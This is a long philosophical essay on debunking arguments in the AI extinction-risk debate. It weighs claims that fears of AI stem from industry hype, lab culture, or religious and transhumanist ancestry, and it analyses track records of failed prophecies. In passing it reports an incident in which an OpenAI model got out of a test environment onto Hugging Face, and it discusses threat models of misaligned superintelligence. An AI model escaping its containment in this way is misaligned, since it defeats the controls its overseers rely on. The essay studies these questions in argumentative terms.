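# Debunking arguments about AI risk: when the origins of a belief count against it

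## What a debunking argument claims

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less confidence because of how people came to hold it. Philosophers have made such arguments against religious faith and moral convictions, usually by tracing these beliefs to upbringing or natural selection. Debunking arguments are also common in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, where people on each side attribute the other side's views to money, group loyalty, wishful thinking or an inherited attraction to apocalyptic ideas. Even if such an explanation were correct, what it would prove is less obvious than the people who offer it tend to assume.

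An unusual number of examples come from September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why in a post on X. He had spent about three years training models there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes the post at length. It had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within the next decade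 above 10%, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026). A Pentagon official dismissed the episode as a doom loop.

Many of the replies discussed why Coxon had given the warning rather than what AI will do. Stauffer (2026) raised the suspicion of a publicity motive in the headline *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, described apocalyptic proclamations from the industry as a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. This reply claims that companies issue warnings because doing so is profitable. It leaves open whether the product is dangerous, since a company can profit from a true warning as well as from a false one.

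A second group of critics heard an old song. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) set Coxon beside the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who in 1970 forecast mass starvation, and President Jimmy Carter, who warned in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Here the alleged cause is a standing appetite for doom, which moves to a new object whenever the last one disappoints. The diagnosis would read the same whatever AI systems were capable of. (The list of failures can also serve as a track record, and then it becomes an argument of a different kind: forecasts like this one have usually failed, so this one probably will too. That does bear on AI, to the extent that AI resembles harvests and oil fields.)

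The editorial also shortened Coxon's words. It attributes to him the prediction that AI "can kill us all", but he wrote that the people building AI believe it could. This matters because much of what Coxon told the public was testimony about other people's beliefs. Anyone who raised their own estimate after reading the thread was relying on the judgment of researchers they had never met, and it is fair to ask how those researchers formed it.

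Here, a pessimist is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly likely, and an optimist is someone who thinks it is very unlikely, even if they are gloomy about AI in other ways. Both have first-order arguments, meaning arguments about AI itself and not about the people who discuss it. The pessimist's argument, in Hubinger's version (quoted by NDTV), is that present models pose little risk, but that AI which improves itself may soon produce a superintelligence nobody yet knows how to align. The optimist's argument, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), is that machines show no sign of wanting to take over and that nobody has explained how even a clever and hostile one would kill every human.

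### Kahane's schema

The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), reduced arguments of this type to two premises and a conclusion. Kahane was writing about ethics, but nothing in the form depends on that. Lightly reworded:

1. Causal premise: some process X explains why a person S believes that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
3. Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

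An off-track process is one that would produce the same belief whether or not the belief was true. Someone is then about as likely to believe p if p is false as if p is true, so their believing it is no evidence about p. The standard illustration comes from Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), which describes one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. Someone who discovers that a pill is their only ground for an opinion about Waterloo ought to suspend that opinion until they have looked it up. This applies even to people who took the second pill, whose belief is true, because the schema's conclusion concerns justification and a true belief can be unjustified.

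The same form of argument can be used against a pessimist. Suppose an alignment researcher at Anthropic puts the chance of extinction above 10%. The causal premise is that she believes this because she spends her days among people who believe it. The epistemic premise is that newcomers absorb the prevailing opinion of a workplace whether or not it is correct. The conclusion is that her confidence is unjustified. This is a tidier version of what the security writer Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, wrote about Coxon, whom he pictured "huffing the fumes" of the labs. The epistemic premise is the more doubtful of the two. A junior doctor also picks up beliefs about dosages from the people on the ward, and nobody trusts those beliefs less for that reason. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority, as Constantin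 reported. Hamiel could explain this by senior staff's longer exposure to the prevailing opinion. A pessimist could explain it by their greater familiarity with the technology, in which case the process that produced their beliefs does respond to the truth.

A debunking argument can be made against an optimist, such as an engineer who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely. The causal premise is that he thinks so because his salary, his shares and his opinion of himself all depend on the work continuing. The second premise is that those pressures would push him toward a comfortable view whether AI was safe or lethal. The conclusion is that his confidence is unjustified. Coxon came close to arguing this way in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and about China, and said that it could help people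 justify pressing ahead. He was explaining the belief that the race must continue, which someone can hold without being an optimist about extinction, but his explanation has the same structure, combining a cause with a suspicion that it would have operated regardless of the facts.

The schema makes it easier to see when two debunkers contradict each other. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) alleged that Coxon belonged to an organized ideological group before he took either job. Goertzel places the group within effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has long taken an interest in AI risk. If Goertzel is right, the labs did not cause Coxon's fear, though they may have strengthened it. If Hamiel is right that the labs explain the fear, the earlier membership matters much less. These explanations compete, so a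 reader who finds both convincing should probably be less sure of each.

A debunker also has to specify S, the person or group whose belief is in question. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's thread travelled so much further than earlier warnings from better-known people. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which made much the same complaint, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first two days. Lichtenberg suggested that part of the answer is that the public had meanwhile turned against data centers. Another part may be what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can amplify a false warning as readily as a true one,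 so it comes very close to the definition of an off-track process. But S here is the public. If millions of people became alarmed because the thread was everywhere, their alarm is weaker evidence, but that doesn't weaken the evidence from Hubinger's alarm, which he already had. Lichtenberg concluded only that the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim more credible than Sharma's.

### What follows if the argument succeeds

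The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can count against a belief. Someone sees a wall that looks red and believes that it is red. If a trustworthy friend who painted the wall says it is white, that is rebutting evidence, because it supports the conclusion that the belief is false. If the friend says only that a red lamp is shining on the wall, that is undercutting evidence, because it removes the support that the wall's appearance gave the belief, though the wall may still be red.

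Debunking arguments undercut a belief by removing support for it, so how far confidence should fall depends on what other support remains. Suppose a reader gave extinction a 2% chance before September, moved to 10% because of Hubinger's statement, and then became persuaded that Hubinger's figure reflected only the mood of his office. The reader should go back to about 2%. Going to zero would require a further argument that either attacked the reasons behind the original 2% or showed directly that AI could not cause extinction. Evidence that people would detect and defeat a hostile system would be rebutting evidence, and Marcus hints at it when he complains that pessimists underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

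Undercutting evidence need not concern anyone's psychology, though. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a closed test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) responds with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's observation that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. If that is the full story, the incident is weaker evidence that AI systems escape competent control. Mitchell's observation undercuts Coxon's example without mentioning Coxon, and is entirely a first-order argument.

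The genetic fallacy is the error of treating facts about a belief's origin as if they settled whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake seizing its own tail. A reverie is a poor guide to the structure of a molecule, but benzene is a ring. In the AI dispute, the fallacy would be to conclude that AI is safe because the companies gain from frightening people. Few writers argue this so directly, but some come close. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complained that journalists had hardly examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and held that the real counter-argument concerns framing, not numbers or probabilities. That may well be a fair complaint about whom broadcasters treat as experts, but it is an incomplete reply to the claim that everyone may die, because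 that claim is about a probability, and a badly framed probability can still be high. A debunking argument avoids the fallacy as long as it stops at the schema's third line.

A plain ad hominem is cruder than either, because it attacks the speaker without explaining how he came to his belief. Marcus, who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction by 2030, objected to several attacks of this kind: falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, a thread casting him as a Democratic operative "without real evidence", and a description of him as entry-level when he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Even if all of these had been accurate, they would still have lacked a causal premise. How long someone worked at a laboratory is relevant when an audience is taking his word for what happens there, because it affects how much he could have seen, but it has no bearing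 on an argument that the audience can check without him.

### Insincerity, bias and ancestry

Critics of Coxon's warning ran together three charges that need different evidence.

One charge is that Coxon did not mean what he said. This would undermine his testimony, but it is not strictly a debunking argument, because it denies that he holds the belief at all. The best evidence against it is that he left Anthropic before his shares vested. He told Axios that staff must stay six months, and he left after four. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which gives the theory that his warnings are marketing some support, though less than if he had vested shares in both companies. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety was booking his interviews, after he had insisted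 that he was working with no outside organization. If true, that is a reason to trust his word less in general, but hardly a reason to think he feels safe, because people hire publicists for causes they believe in. Goertzel alleges an orchestrated campaign but still calls the conviction heartfelt. Hubinger and Marks said much the same about their colleagues' beliefs while still employed at Anthropic. Of the three charges, this one looks the weakest in Coxon's case.

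Ball accuses Coxon and Hubinger of bias but thinks they acted in good faith. According to the standfirst to his first article, working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". This argument fits Kahane's schema, provided somebody supplies the causal premise. Two of Ball's other complaints do not fit it. He objects that Coxon's CNN answer needed no inside knowledge and that Hubinger gave no derivation for his 10%, but these are defects in the reasons offered and would be equally serious whoever offered them. Ball's second article does better. He argues there that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things beyond ordinary comprehension, and now seems to believe it. Such vanity would inflate a person's estimate of AI's power whether or not the power was real, so it is at least the right kind of cause. Hamiel's version has a different problem.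 He declares the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and then sets out to explain why people fall for it. His explanation will satisfy people who already agree with him, but it gives others no independent reason to suspect error, meaning a reason that does not assume an answer to the disputed question.

The third charge is against the idea itself, whoever holds it. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls the end of the world "one of humanity's oldest catch cries", and the Issues & Insights editorial takes a similar line. Coxon's shares and Hubinger's good faith don't affect this charge, because a belief with suspect origins would be just as suspect in an honest outsider. The charge is hard to square with the story that the fear is a publicity stunt. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the stunt story is "demonstrably false", since these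 concerns go back decades, to well before Anthropic or OpenAI existed (the transcript is on openparliament.ca). Ball, from the opposite side, also notes that Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were giving such warnings years ago. This history shows that the two companies didn't invent the fear, but it can also be used by anyone who regards the fear as folklore. To use it against the belief, they would have to show that a researcher like Hubinger, who says he is worried about systems that improve themselves, got the worry from the folklore and would have it whatever the systems did.

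## The case that fear of AI descends from religion and transhumanism

Scholars of religion were trying to trace ideas in the AI laboratories back to folklore well before Coxon resigned. Many of them regard talk about the future of AI as a secular eschatology, a doctrine about the end of history that has the form of a religious one but leaves out God. Their case is more careful than the newspaper version, and most of them do not conclude that AI is safe.

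Those who argue this make three claims, often together: that belief in AI doom resembles belief in the end times, that it descends from that belief, and that it meets the same psychological need. Anyone can check the resemblance by comparing the two stories. Resemblance doesn't establish descent, which requires a record of who read, taught or funded whom. The claim about need is probably the hardest to prove, because the evidence has to include people who had the need but never came to fear AI. Descent and need can supply the causal premise in Kahane's schema, but resemblance can't, because it isn't a cause of anything.

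### Resemblance

Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation in the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular science books on robotics and AI, notably those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both writers were frustrated by the limits of the body and looked forward to a paradise that people would enter by copying their minds into machines. They relied on evolution, rather than God, to guarantee that this paradise would come.

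These books are hopeful, though. Kurzweil welcomes the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to follow. Geraci's evidence therefore fits AI optimism better than Hubinger's views, and anyone who cites it against the pessimists needs a further argument that it applies to them too.

In a debate reported in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, compared the Singularity with the Rapture, the moment in some American theology when God lifts the chosen out of the world. She added that in stories of AI catastrophe a new social order follows the destruction, much as a new heaven and a new earth do in the Book of Revelation. Singler was asking how people describe the danger and why they keep choosing between salvation and annihilation when they do. She did not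 offer the comparison as a reason to worry less.

For her fieldwork, she attended a conference in Britain of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. When she remarked that their search for an ultimate good sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it. She also studied the reaction to Roko's Basilisk on LessWrong, the web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence would do more good the sooner it existed, and so might punish everyone who had known of the possibility and failed to help build it. It could punish even the dead by simulating their minds and tormenting the simulations forever. Yudkowsky banned the subject, saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Several forum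 members noticed that they had heard something like this in Sunday school. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, calls it "AI hell" in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, and he means the comparison almost literally.

Few ideas about AI resemble Christian doctrine as closely as the Basilisk, but its moral is the opposite of the pessimists'. The Basilisk punishes people who fail to build superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky wants nobody to build it. A person can also worry about AI systems with the wrong goals without ever considering the Basilisk.

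Ruby Thelot (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that warnings about AI should matter less to policymakers because they resemble older apocalyptic stories, and that they are interesting mainly for the old, repressed fears they reveal. This is the boldest conclusion drawn from the likeness. Thelot finds six stages in most stories about the end of an age: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a saving intervention and a utopia. In the AI version, the soiled world is the frail human body, the prophecy is that technology will free people from it, and the tribulation is job losses and upheaval. A superintelligence with the wrong values then threatens everyone, a researcher saves them by solving the alignment problem, and abundance follows.

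The template is too loose for that. Thelot's examples of it include an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit the template too, with a prophecy and a call for a saving intervention, and it would still be true. The AI version also combines the views of different groups. Optimists contribute the escape from the body, pessimists the extinction, and economists who worry about jobs the tribulation. Someone like Hubinger need not hold all of these views.

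One way to weigh the resemblance is by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that AI could kill everyone, and the evidence is that the people who warn of it sound apocalyptic. If AI is harmless and the warnings come from inherited habit, they would certainly sound that way. But if AI is deadly, people who grew up surrounded by Christian imagery would use the same language, as Elon Musk did when he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Both probabilities are high, so the ratio is close to one, and the tone of the warnings should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

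Thomas Moynihan draws some less obvious parallels between religion and AI debates in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. Moynihan is a historian of ideas who has worked at a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or its whole future. Late medieval theologians distinguished the ways God actually behaves from the much wider range of things God could do, and some of them found the wider range terrifying. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He also describes the Brethren of the Free Spirit as medieval accelerationists, because they believed that what is godly lies beyond all moral restraint and tried to live accordingly. He places Gregory of Nyssa, who warned in the fourth century against reaching perfection too quickly, on the other side.

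Yet Moynihan thinks the comparison fails in an important way. In an apocalypse, God delivers justice and history turns out to have had a purpose. Extinction would instead end the moral order, because the universe would carry on without the only creatures known to care about right and wrong. He argued in a 2020 book that this idea of extinction is distinctly modern. It fits Hubinger's warning well, since a machine that killed everyone would redeem nobody. It fits less well when a pessimist also believes that a properly aligned superintelligence would abolish death and fill the galaxy with happy minds. That future resembles heaven, so Singler's observation about choosing between salvation and annihilation applies directly.

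### Descent

Geraci writes that the salvation people expect from technology "has its roots in Christian theology" in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from a later book that begins with the apocalyptic thinking of medieval Europe. A link that old doesn't single out anyone, because every European science can be traced back in part to medieval Christians. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, provides a more recent link. He called his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* and compared the misuse of automation to the sin of sorcery. Arc's *The deep spiritual history of AI* takes this as a sign that theology was the real framework for his late thinking.

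The most detailed genealogy covers a much shorter period. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained how they fit together in a Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The extropians were the first organized transhumanists, in the late 1980s and 1990s. Singularitarians expected self-improving AI to bring about the transhumanist future, and cosmists expected humans to merge with machines and spread through space. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both came out of the extropian movement. Rationalism, which tries to improve people's reasoning, grew out of Yudkowsky's forum, and effective altruists applied similar methods to charity.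 Some of them then became longtermists, who make the far future a moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then.

On this account, the fear of AI grew out of hope for it. People in all these groups saw artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do whatever a human mind can, as the quickest route to utopia. As AGI came closer, some of them began to worry that it might turn on its makers. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper and explains that they treat the utopia and the apocalypse as two sides of one coin.

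Torres can also show that these ideas reached the companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Jaan Tallinn, who helped found two organizations devoted to existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind. Anthropic started with money from backers in effective altruism. A claim of descent requires this kind of record, and critics mostly dispute how much these links explain, not whether they exist.

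The movement plainly passed on a view of how much extinction would matter. Torres quotes a calculation by Bostrom that gives a 1% chance to a future containing 10^52 digital lives, which makes the expected number of lives 10^50. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or one part in 10^20, then saves 10^30 lives in expectation, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will care about AI risk even at odds of one in a billion. But the reasoning takes the probability as an input, so it can't explain why Hubinger puts the odds above one in ten.

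Ozy Brennan, writing from inside the rationalist movement, argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Brennan says that people who reshape their lives around AI risk generally expect advanced AI within decades, and that no significant number of them are acting on one-in-a-billion odds. On this view, whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might drive humanity extinct in 30 years, not on what they believe about future generations.

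Another difficulty is that the bundle includes people with opposite expectations. Torres includes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks doom is very unlikely and for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's gate, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old who had written that he feared AI would cause human extinction. Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", Religion News Service reports. Goertzel, who attributed Coxon's warning to an organized ideological group, wrote a cosmist manifesto and so also belongs to the bundle. If the same intellectual background produced both Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom and Andreessen's lack of concern, it can't explain the difference between them.

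Torres answers that this is a family quarrel, and that "family disputes can be vicious". Epstein likewise speaks of sects and denominations. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* defends the term by imagining a conversation among people who argue over whether humans should live on as uploaded minds beside the superintelligence or needn't survive at all, a dispute that makes sense only among people who already agree on a great deal. Brennan accepts part of this. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats, they write, would notice mainly that both sides believe in elections and free speech. Yudkowsky and Andreessen similarly agree that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. But Brennan objects that people can share premises without sharing a creed. Plenty of effective altruists find the arguments about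 AI risk convincing and have no wish to become posthuman. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the concept is "highly polemical" and leaves out parts of the history of AI that don't fit it.

The genealogy works best against the assumptions that the two camps share, especially the assumption that AI is about to change everything. If that assumption is inherited, pessimists and accelerationists should both become less confident, which favors people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology. But Torres, the best-known critic of the doomers' intellectual ancestry, is a pessimist. They believe that any attempt to build the TESCREAL utopia will end in human extinction, and that even in the best case the race to AGI leaves the species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Torres uses the genealogy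 mainly to discredit what Silicon Valley wants, and it is better suited to that than to lowering anyone's estimate of the danger.

Gebru and Torres trace the values of the bundle further back, to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents this as the thesis of their paper. A central figure is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, replied in The Immanent Frame in August 2026 that eugenics was normal science in the early twentieth century and had connections almost everywhere. Statistics developed alongside it. An association that widespread can't single out AI research, and nobody rejects a clinical trial because Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistics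 of correlation. Van Geuns similarly objects that Torres uses the phrase "secular religion" to expose people, when she thinks it should help scholars decide where to look.

Some pessimists about AI came from other traditions. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, six years before Huxley popularized "transhumanism" and more than three decades before the extropians. Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, so someone could still trace his view to earlier stories. But any one tradition explains less of the worry when people from different traditions keep arriving at it.

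### Need

Torres offers the best first-hand evidence for the psychological claim, having grown up in an evangelical community and lost their faith. Transhumanism then "filled the void that was left behind" and gave them a sense of purpose, they said in Document Journal's *The myth of Silicon Valley messiahs and the rise of TESCREALism* (2024). In the Truthdig article, Torres makes a similar claim about the movement's founders, describing them as atheists who missed the meaning and hope that religion provides and invented a replacement. This replacement offers eternal life and even a version of resurrection, through companies that freeze the dead in the hope that someone will learn how to revive them.

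Epstein argues that people evolved religious patterns of thought to cope with anxiety about death and the future, and that the technology industry's insular culture keeps reproducing them. His examples include Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who registered a church for the worship of an AI godhead, and Kurzweil, who takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day in the hope of living until the machines arrive. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who sells health supplements, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity are "the same thing" in his mind.

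If someone could prove this claim about pessimists, it would undermine their belief more than resemblance or descent would. A craving for meaning or for escape from death would operate whether or not AI was dangerous, so it is an off-track process. But nearly all of Epstein's examples are people who hope to be saved. Fear of death readily explains why someone would believe that machines will make him immortal, but not why he would believe that they will kill him and his children within ten years.

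A debunker can answer that believing in doom meets another need, the need to matter. Torres collects evidence for this, including a remark by Luke Muehlhauser, a former colleague of Yudkowsky, that it falls to mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers to save the world. People in those professions might well enjoy believing that. Singler's work also suggests that doom meets this need, since prophecy has always been a call to action as well as a forecast, and action gives people something to do with their dread. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if comfort, terror and self-importance can all meet a need, the theory is compatible with almost any belief about AI. The claim would be stronger if surveys found that researchers who crave significance are more frightened than equally knowledgeable colleagues who don't.

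Torres's own history fits the theory poorly in one respect. Transhumanism filled the void with its promise of paradise. Torres has since left the movement and calls themself an "ardent apostate", but still expects the race to AGI to end in extinction. So in the one case with detailed testimony, the fear did not depend on belonging to the movement that filled the void.

Brennan sees nothing sinister in the need for purpose. They point out that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and add, flippantly, that if a community that works for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is all for religion. A wish to matter also leads people into cancer research, but that is no reason to discount cancer mortality figures, because the figures have other support.

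### Löwith, Blumenberg and the idea of progress

Philosophers debated an argument of this kind in the mid-twentieth century, about belief in progress. Karl Löwith, a German philosopher, argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress is secularized eschatology. Christians had a reason to think that history was leading somewhere, because God had promised that it was. Modern thinkers kept this expectation after they stopped believing in the promise. Löwith concluded that progress is an illegitimate idea, taken from a religion that its believers claim to have left behind. Readers were receptive to the argument after the war, when followers of several godless philosophies seemed to have repeated the persecutions of the religions those philosophies replaced.

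Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that Löwith had the history wrong. He argued that in Christian eschatology the end breaks into history from outside, whereas people extrapolate progress from what they can already see happening within history, such as the accumulation of discoveries from one generation to the next. Nor did anybody have to take the idea from Christianity. In Moynihan's account, Blumenberg thought people could start seeing themselves as makers of their own history because the end kept failing to arrive.

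But Blumenberg granted that the idea of progress had inherited a question from Christianity, which had taught Europeans to expect an answer to what history as a whole is for. When they stopped believing the Christian answer, they kept asking the question, and progress became the new answer. Blumenberg called this reoccupation. It explains why people stretched a reasonable idea about the growth of knowledge into theories of history's final goal, which it could never support. He blamed this mostly on the inherited question and still accepted the modest idea of progress.

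Löwith's argument applies fairly easily to AI. Early Christians expected the end of the world because they believed God had revealed it to them, and today's pessimists still expect it without believing in the revelation. This would badly undermine their view if revelation were the only reason anyone had ever had for expecting a catastrophe, but Hubinger has a different reason, the prospect of self-improving AI. Löwith's charge of illegitimacy holds only if that reason is bad. It may be, but the history of theology cannot show that.

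Applying Blumenberg, Moynihan thinks that the danger from AI is real and has its own grounds, but that ideas like existential risk are "treacherously well-shaped" to fill the gaps left by disappointed religious hopes. His main example is the expectation that an aligned superintelligence would bring history to a final, optimal state, which people should then lock in for the rest of time. He also mentions Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote with great self-pity about the eventual death of the universe. Moynihan suggests that only someone who still half expected eternal life could feel cheated of it. He admits that he overreached in the same way in the closing pages of his 2020 book, where he speculated about an ultimate triumph of intellect over nature.

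Blumenberg's suspicion is more useful than Löwith's because it can apply to one part of a belief and not another. The question of whether engineers can verify the goals of a system cleverer than they are is about machines, while the question of whether the next few years will settle the fate of the cosmos forever is much closer to the kind we inherited from Christianity. A pessimist who accepts Blumenberg's account can keep a probability estimate that rests on the first question and distrust any urgency that comes from the second. In practice the two are hard to separate. Moynihan worries that cosmic stakes overwhelm people's decisions and lead them to act rashly, and someone in that state may also read an ambiguous experiment as more alarming than it is. The inheritance could therefore inflate the probability estimate too, and checking whether it has would mean re-examining the experiments.

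Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, took a similar position in his debate with Singler. According to The Korea Daily, he argued that nobody should dismiss the risks of AI just because the language around them sounds like prophecy, and he pointed to its effects on warfare, health care and education. Those effects show that AI already matters, but they don't show that it could kill everyone, the part of the warning that sounds most like prophecy.

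### The record of failed prophecies

People who compare fear of AI to religion often list failed predictions of the end of the world. Used as a track record, such a list requires no theory about why people believe what they do. It gives a base rate, the frequency with which something happens in similar cases. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, none of which took place. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of turning such a record into a probability, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the tally. With no successes in 200 attempts, the chance that the next prediction comes true is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. An optimist could reasonably start from a figure like that and ask what evidence about AI would justify a higher one.

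*Memetic Judo #1*, a post that collects replies for people who keep meeting this argument, concedes that the argument is valid but calls it weak. One weakness is the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. Most entries on the doomsday list are religious. Will Petillo, who contributed a section to the post, proposes counting only alarms that many relevant experts supported, and lists four. The Malthusian crisis of overpopulation was a false alarm. The hole in the ozone layer and nuclear war were real dangers that international cooperation averted (so far, in the case of nuclear war), and climate change would probably have been disastrous if nobody had done anything. Counting the last three as real dangers gives a chance of two in three under Laplace's rule, more than a hundred times the estimate from the doomsday list.

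Petillo's reference class is biased in the pessimists' favor, however. He says he compiled it from memory, and he counts a danger as real even if the disaster never came, whereas a prediction on the Wikipedia list counts as correct only if the world ended. By that stricter standard, his four cases contain no successes either, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of one in six, which is that high mainly because there are so few cases. The ozone hole warning was also not a forecast of human extinction. His examples do support the more modest generalization that when a large share of the relevant experts raise an alarm, they have usually found a real danger.

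History also supports other inductions. The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy observes that the greatest damage a single technology can do has grown from the club to the sword to gunpowder to the nuclear arsenal, and he expects it eventually to cover the whole planet. A commenter on the same post noted that new machines nearly always break down when first run at full power, and that a rogue AI would have to work on its first attempt against opponents with more resources. Both are fair generalizations from history, but they support opposite conclusions. Choosing among such inductions requires deciding which past cases AI resembles in the respects that matter, which is largely a first-order question about AI.

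Forecasts also belong together when people arrive at them in the same way. Many of the prophets on the list worked from scripture. If people who trace fear of AI to religion could show that AI researchers' forecasts come from the same process, restated in technical terms, then descent would matter a good deal, because the record of the 200 would apply to those researchers with nearly full force. Showing that some researchers once belonged to a movement with religious overtones falls well short of showing that their forecasts come from that process.

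The other weakness is specific to predictions of extinction. No one survives to record a correct one, so survivors see only failed predictions, however often such predictions are right. If experts on each of a hundred planets predicted extinction and were right on ten, historians on the other ninety would all find that such predictions had never come true. Historians on the surviving planets would find the same thing if the experts had been right on fifty.

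This argument gives pessimists only limited support, because it covers only forecasts of human extinction, and many failed predictions were of disasters that would have left plenty of survivors. Most of humanity would have lived to record the famines Ehrlich predicted, so their failure to occur was ordinary evidence against his methods. Survival can also be informative to people who could not have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have noticed a hit, but he would still be right to suspect that they weren't trying to kill him. Similarly, if each of 200 past prophecies had carried a 10% chance of extinction, humanity would have had less than a one in a billion chance of surviving them all. Humanity did survive, so the prophecies almost certainly didn't all carry that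 chance. This is a good reason to think poorly of the prophets on the list, but a much weaker reason to think poorly of Hubinger, because humanity has never yet shared the planet with a machine more intelligent than itself.

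## The case that warnings about AI serve the people who give them

On November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on their own industry within hours of each other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators stationed in the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that most businesses have fought limits on competition, and suggested that maybe people should believe the companies. Critics suspect that the companies benefit from expressing fear in public. If they are right, the fear of AI can be explained without medieval theology.

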